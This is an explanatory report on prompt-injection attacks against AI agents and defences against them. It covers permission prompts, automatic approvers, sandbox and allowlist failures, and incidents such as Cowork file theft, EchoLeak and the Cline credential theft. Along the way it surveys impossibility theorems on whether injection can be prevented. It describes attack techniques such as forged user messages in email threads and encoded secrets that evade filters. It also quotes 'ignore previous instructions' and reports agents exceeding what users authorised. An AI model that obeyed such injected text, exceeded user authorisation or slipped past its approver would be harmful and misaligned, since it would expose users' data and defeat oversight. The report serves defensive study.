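We can't tell from reports of such failures how often attacks succeed, because companies choose which incidents to publish and outside researchers choose which products to attack. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. These results reflect what researchers were working on and can't be used to estimate how often criminals attack.

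A successful attack can also look like normal use in a company's logs, so the company can't count it. If injected text gets an agent to send data through a tool it is allowed to use, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call", as Anthropic puts it.

### What users do with permission prompts

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Both figures come from Anthropic's own usage data.

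A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one request in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 99. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed.

Anthropic paid a research vendor to test whether people notice a dangerous permission request. The vendor had 1,053 professional testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also tested the same commands on its automatic approver, a model that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The company published the totals and the cases in which the testers and the approver disagreed, and the remaining counts can be calculated by subtraction.

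| | Automatic approver blocked it | Automatic approver allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Human testers would have added little as a second check, because they refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the approver missed. They also became less careful, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

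The testers were not risking their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a developer working on a live database. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make the automatic approver the default. But independent research finds that approval often fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, often because users wanted to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

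Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar permission prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

Adding more approval prompts can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two versions of the same coding agent. One requests approval for five actions, and the reviewer reads each request. The other requests approval for hundreds, and by the three-hundredth the reviewer is approving everything, including a malicious action.

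A sandbox reduces the number of permission prompts, because commands that can do little harm don't need approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the sandbox cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. That figure measures convenience, not how many attacks the sandbox stopped. Fewer prompts are easier to read carefully, but the testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. The sandbox's main security benefit is that it still limits what a command can do when the user approves it by mistake.

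### The automatic approver

Users who don't want constant permission prompts often have only one alternative, which is to let a language model review the agent's actions for them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which examined five commercial agents, found that users may have little or no control over that model.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an approver that sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's own explanations. Injected text in a web page therefore can't reach the approver directly, and a deceived agent can't justify its actions to the approver. The approver's fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and its slower second stage reasons about whatever the first one blocked.

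| Anthropic's test set | Error counted | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents | harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts at data theft | dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the product usable, but it lets through more dangerous actions. The 17% is the share of overeager actions it missed, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, so it is not an attack success rate. The estimate is also imprecise, because about nine misses in 52 cases gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

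In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver had identified the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. One user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the approver treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history. An agent told to pay the invoices in a mailbox raises the same problem of judging what the user has authorised.

An outside test that focused on such cases, summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, produced much worse results. The testers wrote 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, such as cleaning up old branches or cancelling a job, and the system allowed 115 (81%) of the 142 risky actions that followed. Some of those actions never reached the approver, because auto mode exempts certain kinds, such as edits to project files. The approver missed 70% of the risky actions that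 did reach it. The miss rate depends heavily on how clearly users say what they want, so neither 17% nor 81% applies generally.

In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It justified the change by comparing the approver with typical users, a low standard given how little the testers caught. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

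### Settings that ran before the user had consented

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in which Claude Code processed a project's contents too early. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project to review someone's changes. Its settings file contained a command to run automatically. Claude Code read the file at startup and ran the command before asking "Do you trust this folder?"

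Exploiting these flaws did not require deceiving the model, so hierarchy training could not have helped. Nor could the permission prompt, however carefully the user read it. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before it reads or runs anything in a project's configuration. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet, even though the files are on the user's own computer.

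### An approved address

Cowork's virtual machine blocks most network traffic, but Cowork needs Anthropic's API, so the API's address was on the allowlist. The API also accepts file uploads and stores each file in the account whose API key is sent with the request. A hostile file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's key. Claude followed the instructions, and the proxy let the user's files through to the attacker's account because the API's address was permitted.

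The sandbox enforced its policy correctly, but the policy was based on the mistaken assumption that a request's address shows its purpose. A request's effect depends on the address, the operation and the account. The allowlist checked only the address, so each entry allowed everything the host could do.

Anthropic's fix was a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that forwards requests to the company's API only if they carry the token issued to that virtual machine. A request with an attacker's key is therefore rejected. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch content from elsewhere. The check has to happen in the virtual machine because, on Anthropic's servers, a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer. The fix closes only one route through one address, so an operator who adds other hosts has to work out separately what each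 of them allows.

Anthropic's later account of the incident is also selective, crediting a third-party disclosure but not mentioning an earlier report of the underlying flaw. According to PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Johann Rehberger had found the flaw in claude.ai before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. PromptArmor, a security firm, demonstrated the file theft against Claude Haiku, a small model, two days after Cowork's launch. In a separate test, it also succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5.

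Anthropic concludes that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself". The virtual machines, seccomp and gVisor held, while Anthropic's own proxy and start-up code failed. Well-resourced attackers have tested the standard components for years, and each does a narrow job that many products share. Custom code relies on new assumptions about one product, which few outsiders have had time to test. But attackers in these incidents had easier routes than breaking the virtual machine, so its record here is only weak evidence of how well it would resist a direct attack.

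### Persuading the model and persuading the user

The restructuring email that OpenAI described in March 2026 worked in half of its tests. It was hard to filter because the attacker's instructions looked like part of the user's request. The user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might have information about a new employee process. The email listed ordinary office tasks, including finding an employee's name and address, and claimed that the assistant had full authorisation to submit those details to a compliance system.

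OpenAI says that filters on incoming text usually miss fully developed attacks like this one. The success rate applies to one email and one user request, so it is weak evidence of how often other attacks work.

OpenAI says the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. It gives no counts, but the trend is plausible. Training has made models better at resisting blunt commands, so the attacks that still succeed are more likely to be persuasive. Much of the text that got past filters in Nasr and colleagues' tests was of this kind. OpenAI also says that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, but that excludes any attacks it hasn't noticed.

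An attacker can also persuade the user to give the agent harmful instructions. In one exercise, this led Claude Code to send out an employee's credentials in 24 of 25 runs. A classifier that compares the agent's actions with the user's wishes would not catch this, because the actions match what the user asked for. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

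After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Staff then added a unique marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### EchoLeak and Cline

Other companies' products have failed in similar ways. In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's documents and messages, leak confidential data without the recipient clicking on anything. Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* how the attack got past Microsoft's injection classifier and then the filter that removed suspicious links. The data left through a Microsoft Teams service that Copilot's rules allowed it to contact. As with Cowork, the permitted address could be used for more than its designers had intended.

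Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak in January 2025 and that Microsoft finished the fix in May. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that, according to Microsoft, nobody had exploited the flaw. EchoLeak therefore shows that a widely used product was vulnerable, but not that anyone lost data.

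Cline, which makes a coding agent, used an agent running Claude to sort its bug reports on GitHub, where anyone could file one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records that an unknown person used prompt injection against this agent, then corrupted a cache in Cline's automated build system to obtain the credentials for publishing its software. On February 17, 2026, that person published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which installed another agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers. Cline withdrew its support for the release and revoked the credential the same day.

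OpenClaw is not malware, and *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), a reconstruction of the attack, finds the evidence consistent with a security researcher's demonstration. The same access could have delivered something far worse. The reconstruction dates the credential theft to January 27, three weeks before the release, so a stolen credential can remain usable long after the injection. An agent that sorts bug reports has to read text from strangers but doesn't need any route to publishing credentials. Removing that route would have prevented the unauthorised release even if the model had been completely deceived.

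### Injections on the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) report the largest independent count of injections on web pages in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses in the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. After reviewing the matches to exclude tutorials and articles about prompt injection, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

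Site operators had placed about 81% of these injections on their own sites, and only 1.8% were in comments and other user contributions. The researchers added injections found through two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387. They then classified the injections by apparent purpose, with some falling into more than one category.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
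|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system's output, for example with random numbers | 8,894 |
| Protect the site's content or personal information | 4,093 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Most of these authors seem to want AI systems to leave their sites alone. About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of the total. Of the pages for which the researchers found a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time.

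Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, presenting each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models given the page as plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the markup that shows a passage is hidden, so the injection looks like ordinary content. Developers can avoid this weakness by preserving the page's structure. In six runs, the model warned about the injection and then followed it. The models had no tools, so the test doesn't measure how often an agent would take a harmful action.

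In this collection, 99% of the injections directly tell the model to drop its task. Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so they were bound to find blunt commands, and the figure doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's account of subtle persuasion. An email like the one about the restructuring contains no such phrase, and it would be in a private mailbox that Common Crawl can't reach. The archive also omits most social media, and sites can hide injections from visitors they don't identify as AI agents. The researchers therefore call their count a lower bound.

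Google searched several editions of Common Crawl and also found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results, and messages meant to deter bots. It found few attempts at data theft, and those were unsophisticated. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the underlying counts, so the absolute increase could be small.

Security vendors, which sell protection against these attacks, describe a more serious threat. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes a scam page advertising military-style glasses, with hidden text instructing any AI system that reviewed the advertisement to approve it. Unit 42 considers this the first reported case of its kind, but knows of no confirmed success against a real advertisement checker. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August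 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection. If those tools produce messages tailored to particular companies, a search for known phrases on public pages will miss most of them.

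## Mathematical results and arguments on whether prompt injection can be prevented

Web developers have largely solved SQL injection, a problem much like prompt injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare, according to David C's post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. The debate about whether prompt injection can be fully prevented starts with why the same fix doesn't work for language models.

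### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Websites use SQL to send commands to their databases. A careless site builds each command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor can add a command of their own by typing SQL into the surname box. With a parameterised query, the site instead sends the database a command with an empty slot. The database works out the command's structure first and then treats whatever the visitor typed as a value, so the defence doesn't depend on recognising attacks.

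A language model doesn't separate instructions from data. A database runs instructions and stores data, but a model uses every token in the same way, to predict the next one. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, in which a candidate hides a line telling the model to approve the application. The developer can mark the CV as data, or train the model to disregard commands in it, but both are attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

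A confused deputy is a program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its privileges. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to limit what a deceived model can do. A language model may be unsuitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

This reasoning explains why today's models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, but it doesn't prove that one is impossible. A model that only predicts tokens can still learn to treat them differently according to their origin, and software can use role embeddings to mark that origin in a way an attacker can't forge. But a model may still act on a token marked as data, whereas a database enforces the separation and can't run the contents of the parameter slot.

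OpenAI takes a similar view in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). It compares prompt injection to scams and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", though it expects to reduce the real-world risk substantially. In one example, an email written by OpenAI's automated attacker got the browser agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive, when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security organisation, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). These are expert judgements, not proofs. Models have become much harder to attack since December 2025, but neither David C nor OpenAI based their argument on failure rates at the time.

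### The argument from context

An agent often has a good reason to do what a document says, whereas a database never has a good reason to run a customer's surname as a command. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) bases its argument on this difference. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The agent should process the refund if that is true, but the email is an attack if it is false. The wording is the same in both cases, so no filter can distinguish them from the text alone.

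Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian draw on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and what authorizes the flow. An attacker can misrepresent any of these.

To test current defences, the researchers generated 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differ in one clause. One claims that the user's assistant already has permission to reply, and the other says only that an automated reply would be fine. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard filter, which were given only the emails, could hardly tell them apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The researchers then gave the emails to two models that could send mail, and varied what the user had asked for.

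| User's request | Email | Right action | Llama 3.3 70B replied | Meta-SecAlign replied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| summarise only | neutral | don't reply | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| summarise only | claims permission | don't reply | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| reply where needed | neutral | reply | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| reply where needed | claims permission | reply | 97.7% | 99.8% |

Meta-SecAlign, which Chen and colleagues trained to resist injections, did worse than the model it was based on. The system prompt probably raised all these rates, because it included an instruction to send appropriate replies without asking the user.

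Each model could see what the user had asked for, so these results are mistakes by particular models and don't show that the task is impossible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly replied in only 0.67% of cases. But when a second copy of the model acted as the attacker and revised the emails, with three attempts of up to 15 rounds each, at least one attempt succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user in the quoted thread, which Claude took for the user's own permission. The same emails, unchanged, also worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

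The impossibility argument requires two situations that look identical to the agent. Suppose a supplier emails to say that it has changed banks. In one situation the message is genuine. In the other, an attacker who has taken over the supplier's mailbox sends the same message with the attacker's account number, and nothing available to the agent reveals which account is right. The agent pays with some probability *p*, which must be the same in both situations because everything it observes is the same. Therefore

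P(pays the attacker) + P(refuses the genuine supplier) = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1.

At least one of the two errors has a probability of one half or more. An agent can avoid either error completely only by always making the other.

The proof isn't specific to language models and applies equally to a human accountant. A more intelligent agent therefore can't overcome the limit by reasoning better about the same evidence, but it can look for more evidence. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that such pairs need not exist in every deployment and that verification can remove them. Checking the user's sent mail would expose a forged message, and calling the supplier on a known number would expose the false account. But each check covers only some claims, and the researchers expect autonomous agents to encounter more and more claims they can't check.

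The equation also doesn't determine how much money the agent loses. If one in 10,000 requests to change bank details is fraudulent, an agent that accepts every request is wrong only once in 10,000 requests. But attackers control that proportion, and they would send more fraudulent requests if the agent reliably paid them.

Users can remove some of the ambiguity by giving clearer instructions. In 100 other scenarios, a colleague's email included one request that the agent had the authority to carry out and one that it did not, which was to write to an external contact. GPT-5.4 wrote to the contact in 34% of scenarios, and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user added that external messages needed approval, the rates fell to 0% and 12%, respectively.

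### The Defense Trilemma

The argument from context applies to any decision-maker. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, instead prove a limit on one kind of defence, a wrapper that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. They use the following definitions:

- *X* is the space of possible prompts.
- *f*(*x*) is a score for how badly the model behaves when given prompt *x*.
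- τ is a threshold. A prompt is safe if *f*(*x*) < τ and unsafe if *f*(*x*) > τ.
- *D* is the wrapper, which turns prompt *x* into prompt *D*(*x*).

A wrapper is continuous if similar prompts get similar rewrites. It is utility-preserving if *D*(*x*) = *x* for every safe prompt, and complete if *f*(*D*(*x*)) < τ for every prompt. The theorem is that no wrapper can have all three properties when *f* is continuous, *X* contains both safe and unsafe prompts, and *X* is connected, which roughly means that it is all in one piece. (*X* must also meet a mild technical condition, that any two points have separate neighbourhoods.)

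The proof is easiest to follow when the prompts are simply the numbers from 0 to 1, with *f*(*x*) = *x* and τ = 0.5:

1. The prompts 0.4, 0.49, 0.499 and so on are all safe, so *D* leaves them unchanged.
2. These prompts get closer and closer to 0.5. Since *D* is continuous, their rewrites must get closer and closer to *D*(0.5), so *D*(0.5) = 0.5.
3. The score after rewriting is therefore exactly 0.5. Completeness requires a score below 0.5, so *D* is not complete.

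The general proof works the same way. In a connected space, the safe region always has an edge point that is not itself safe but has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. Its score is exactly τ, and a continuous wrapper that leaves all safe prompts unchanged must leave this point unchanged too. Bhatt and colleagues verified the theory in the proof checker Lean, so the mathematics is sound, but there are doubts about how much it applies to real defences.

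The guaranteed failure is very small. In the example, a wrapper could lower every score above 0.5 to exactly 0.5. This wrapper is continuous, leaves every safe prompt unchanged and never lets a score exceed the threshold. It counts as incomplete only because the definition requires scores strictly below the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues recommend setting τ slightly stricter than necessary, which would make behaviour at the threshold harmless.

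Their stronger theorem guarantees a whole region of prompts that stay unsafe, but it needs an extra condition. Let *z* be the unchanged edge point and *d* its distance from an unsafe prompt *x*. Suppose that *D* increases the distance between any two prompts by at most a factor of *K*, and that the score changes by at most ℓ per unit of distance between a prompt and its rewrite. Then:

1. *D* doesn't move *z*, so *D*(*x*) is at most *Kd* from *z*.
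2. Since *x* is a distance *d* from *z*, *D* moves *x* by at most (*K* + 1)*d*.
3. Rewriting therefore lowers the score by at most ℓ(*K* + 1)*d*.

A prompt *x* at distance *d* from *z* is still unsafe after rewriting if its score *f*(*x*) > τ + ℓ(*K* + 1)*d*. Such prompts exist when the score rises from *z* in some direction faster than ℓ(*K* + 1) per unit of distance.

That can happen only if the wrapper moves prompts in directions where the score changes relatively slowly. If it moves them in the direction where the score changes fastest, ℓ is at least as large as any slope the score can have, and the condition fails. In the one-dimensional example, the score rises at a rate of 1, while ℓ(*K* + 1) = 2, so the stronger theorem doesn't apply.

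The experiments offer little support for the theorem's practical importance. Bhatt and colleagues scored prompts on GPT-5-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo and sorted them into a grid by how indirectly they asked for unsafe content and how much they invoked authority. Both features are more typical of jailbreaks than of indirect injections. The first three tests used a wrapper that leaves prompts unchanged, for which the theorem predicts only that unsafe prompts stay unsafe.

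Another test on GPT-3.5 Turbo used a wrapper that moved prompts almost perpendicular (89.5 degrees) to the direction that would have lowered their scores fastest. The theorem predicted that 3 of the 82 grid cells would stay unsafe, and 68 did, including those three. With discontinuous wrappers, which could jump to safer cells, the number of unsafe cells fell from 66 to zero as the permitted jump grew.

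### Real prompts and real filters

Prompts are sequences of discrete tokens, so the space of real prompts isn't connected. Bhatt and colleagues answer that any finite set of test results fits some continuous score on a connected space, where the theorem holds. This is true, but the unchanged point may then lie between real prompts, in which case no attacker could write it.

Most filters are also discontinuous because they either pass a message or block it. Bhatt and colleagues exempt such filters from the theorem and give an example that succeeds. It leaves every number below 0.5 unchanged and replaces the rest with 0.

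They also prove, without assuming continuity, that a complete, utility-preserving wrapper on a finite set of prompts must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. If it turns an attack into a safe prompt *s*, it must also leave *s* unchanged, so both end up as *s*. Any filter that replaces hostile messages with a standard notice or refusal does this. The model loses the information in the original message, but the filter's purpose is to remove it.

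The trilemma therefore doesn't explain why filters fail in practice. The successful filter in the example is given each prompt's exact score. A real filter has to estimate it, and attackers search for messages that it scores wrongly. Nasr and colleagues found many such messages for every filter they attacked. When a message's safety depends on facts outside it, such as whether a manager approved a refund, the text alone doesn't determine the right score.

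### The inseparability of instructions and data

The trilemma doesn't apply to a defence inside the model, but Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that such a defence can't be perfect either. Their argument covers models that process trusted and untrusted text together, with no enforced barrier between them.

They define a property called semantic-faithful control. A model has this property if, given the same trusted instructions *s*, it always makes the same control decisions for any two untrusted texts *u* and *u*′ that have the same meaning. Control decisions include whether to refuse, call a tool or write to memory. A model lacks the property if, for example, it refuses a request but complies when someone adds a meaningless string of characters. GCG has produced such strings for real models.

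The argument that no training can guarantee this property has three parts. The first is about working out where text came from. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate for guessing the source of one of the model's internal states is

*P* = ½(1 − TV).

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of states and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. For example, if a state can only be A or B, and trusted text produces A 80% of the time while untrusted text produces it 20% of the time, then TV = 0.6. The best strategy is to guess that A came from trusted text and B from untrusted text, which is wrong 20% of the time, matching the formula. The error is zero only if the distributions don't overlap.

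Pant and colleagues point out that a transformer computes each decision from a weighted sum over the text so far, so untrusted text contributes to the decision. Developers also can't train a model on every paraphrase, translation and encoding of a request, because the number is enormous. Correct behaviour on the versions they train on can't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

The error formula is a standard result in statistics, but the paper assumes the overlap that makes the error greater than zero. Single tokens clearly overlap before any processing, because the word "the" has the same embedding in a system message as in an email. But the model's decisions depend on later states, which also reflect a word's position and everything before it.

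Pant and colleagues measured how much these later states differed in Llama 3.1 8B, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. It rose from 0.61 at the first layer they measured to 0.91 in the middle of the model, then fell to 0.76 at the end. Two distributions can have any of these values without overlapping, so the measurements don't establish the overlap that Pant and colleagues infer from them. Ye and colleagues provide better evidence of overlap, because their probe's readings hardly changed when they removed the role tags, but they tested only short conversations in one model.

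The inference from finite training to impossibility is weaker still. Pant and colleagues show that training provides no guarantee on untested text. In the proof of their main theorem, they then conclude that the model fails on some of that text, which doesn't follow. Testing a sorting program on twenty lists doesn't prove that it will sort every list correctly, but it may still do so.

In the researchers' own experiment, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B refused all five injection attempts. The attacks changed the length and wording of the answers, but the researchers concede that these changes do not violate their formal property. The GCG strings are stronger evidence because they turned refusals into compliance, though they show only that the affected models fail.

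Semantic-faithful control also doesn't guarantee resistance to prompt injection. An agent that obeyed every instruction in every email, however the sender worded it, would have the property perfectly because it would treat equivalent texts alike, but any stranger could control it by sending an email.

Developers can't certify that a model is secure against prompt injection by training it and testing it against known attacks. Claude Opus 5, for example, resisted most attempts by one version of the Shade attacker but few by a stronger version.

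### Undecidability and encoded secrets

An older argument uses Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, apply this to filters on a model's output. Since models can write programs, no filter can always determine whether an output is malware. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but point out that it is still hard to establish what an arbitrary program will do.

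Their other result applies to outputs of limited length. If the recipient can decode a message, the encoded version reveals as much as the original, but a filter without the code can't recognise the message. In principle, any text could be an encoding of any other, so a filter that had to account for every possible code would have to block all outputs or none. This extreme case is artificial, because a code designed to turn "good morning" into a particular password must already contain the password.

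Ordinary codes are a more realistic concern. An attacker could instruct an agent to encode a password before sending it, and a filter that searches outgoing messages for the password would miss it. Egress control still works because it restricts where messages can go, regardless of what they contain.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows that an exact guard exists for a model that can produce any output if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether an output complies. If the policy is undecidable, any guard that stops every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

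Many policies that protect agents are easily decidable. Software can check whether a recipient is on a list or a payment is below a limit with a simple comparison. But whether a script will ever delete a file is undecidable in general. Whether an invoice is genuine is a different kind of question, because the answer depends on facts that the invoice may not contain.

### Designs that the theorems exempt

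Both groups of researchers list designs outside their theorems. None of these designs is free.

| Design | Exempt from | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to resist injections | the trilemma | a guarantee against untested attacks |
| Filter that blocks messages outright | the trilemma | harmless messages that the filter blocks by mistake |
| Human approval of each action | both | speed and independence, and protection when people approve without reading |
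| Separate processing of trusted and untrusted text, enforced by the model's architecture | both | freedom to base decisions on what untrusted text says |
| Policy software outside the model, as in CaMeL | both | some tasks in which a document determines the action |

Pant and colleagues also exempt ASIDE, which rotates the embeddings of data tokens. This seems generous, because the model still has to learn to act on the rotation.

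*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a positive result for agents that fix their plan before reading untrusted text. In these agents, a monitor outside the model checks every tool call. The paper compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if an attacker can't use it to learn anything about the user's data that the reference agent wouldn't also reveal.

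This definition allows disclosures that are part of the task. Suppose Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injected instruction to send the calendar reveals nothing that a genuine request wouldn't, so the definition allows the assistant to follow it. The definition forbids following an injected instruction to include a password-reset code, because the reference agent would never send the code.

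Dongol's main theorem concerns a monitor that permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. Such an agent is relatively secure if each injection triggers a single call and if when the model obeys does not depend on the secrets or the monitor's responses. The theorem assumes that the attacker can see the content and order of messages but not their timing. Dongol verified the proof in Isabelle, a proof assistant. David C similarly recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing.

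An agent must give up its sending tool before it reads an email, or an injected call can send private data from the agent's memory before the tool is withdrawn. User approval can leave a similar gap. If Alice approves the next use of the sending tool, an injected call can use that approval to send something else. The call can send only the message she saw if her approval covers that exact message, although an attacker who can measure timing may still learn a little.

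An agent can't read an email and then reply to it if the monitor has withdrawn the sending tool. This loss doesn't violate the definition of security, because the reference agent loses the tool too. As Dongol notes, a monitor that blocked every call would also satisfy the definition. The theorem covers only leaks, so it doesn't apply to an injection that gets the agent to delete files. It also doesn't apply to agents whose model chooses each action as it goes.

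### Whether a low failure rate is enough

A perfect defence may be unnecessary if failures are rare and do little harm. OpenAI's stated goal is for users to trust an agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend", and people trust colleagues even though they can be fooled. OpenAI also expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a human, although using one might not always be practical or affordable.

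OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks generated by GPT-Red and reports that it became highly resistant to them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one kind of direct attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. It also quotes OpenAI as saying that the latest model scored above 97% on several indirect-injection benchmarks.

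Whether such a rate is low enough depends on how much damage each failure does. At the 0.21% that OpenAI measured for indirect attacks on GPT-6 Astra, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would succeed about twice on average. The company would lose up to about $100 if the agent could only issue refunds of $50 or less, but two successes would be far too many if each exposed a customer database. This calculation assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt.

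A new architecture might reduce the risk further. Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection to buffer overflows, in which an attacker gets a computer to run data as code. From 2003, processors could mark areas of memory as non-executable, which stopped the simplest attacks. Attackers then reused code already in memory. Pant and colleagues say it took about three decades and many combined measures, including safer programming languages, to bring the problem under control.

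A language model with a barrier like those in hardware could prevent untrusted text from acting as a command. But it would have to use some of that text as information, so it could still pay a fraudulent invoice.
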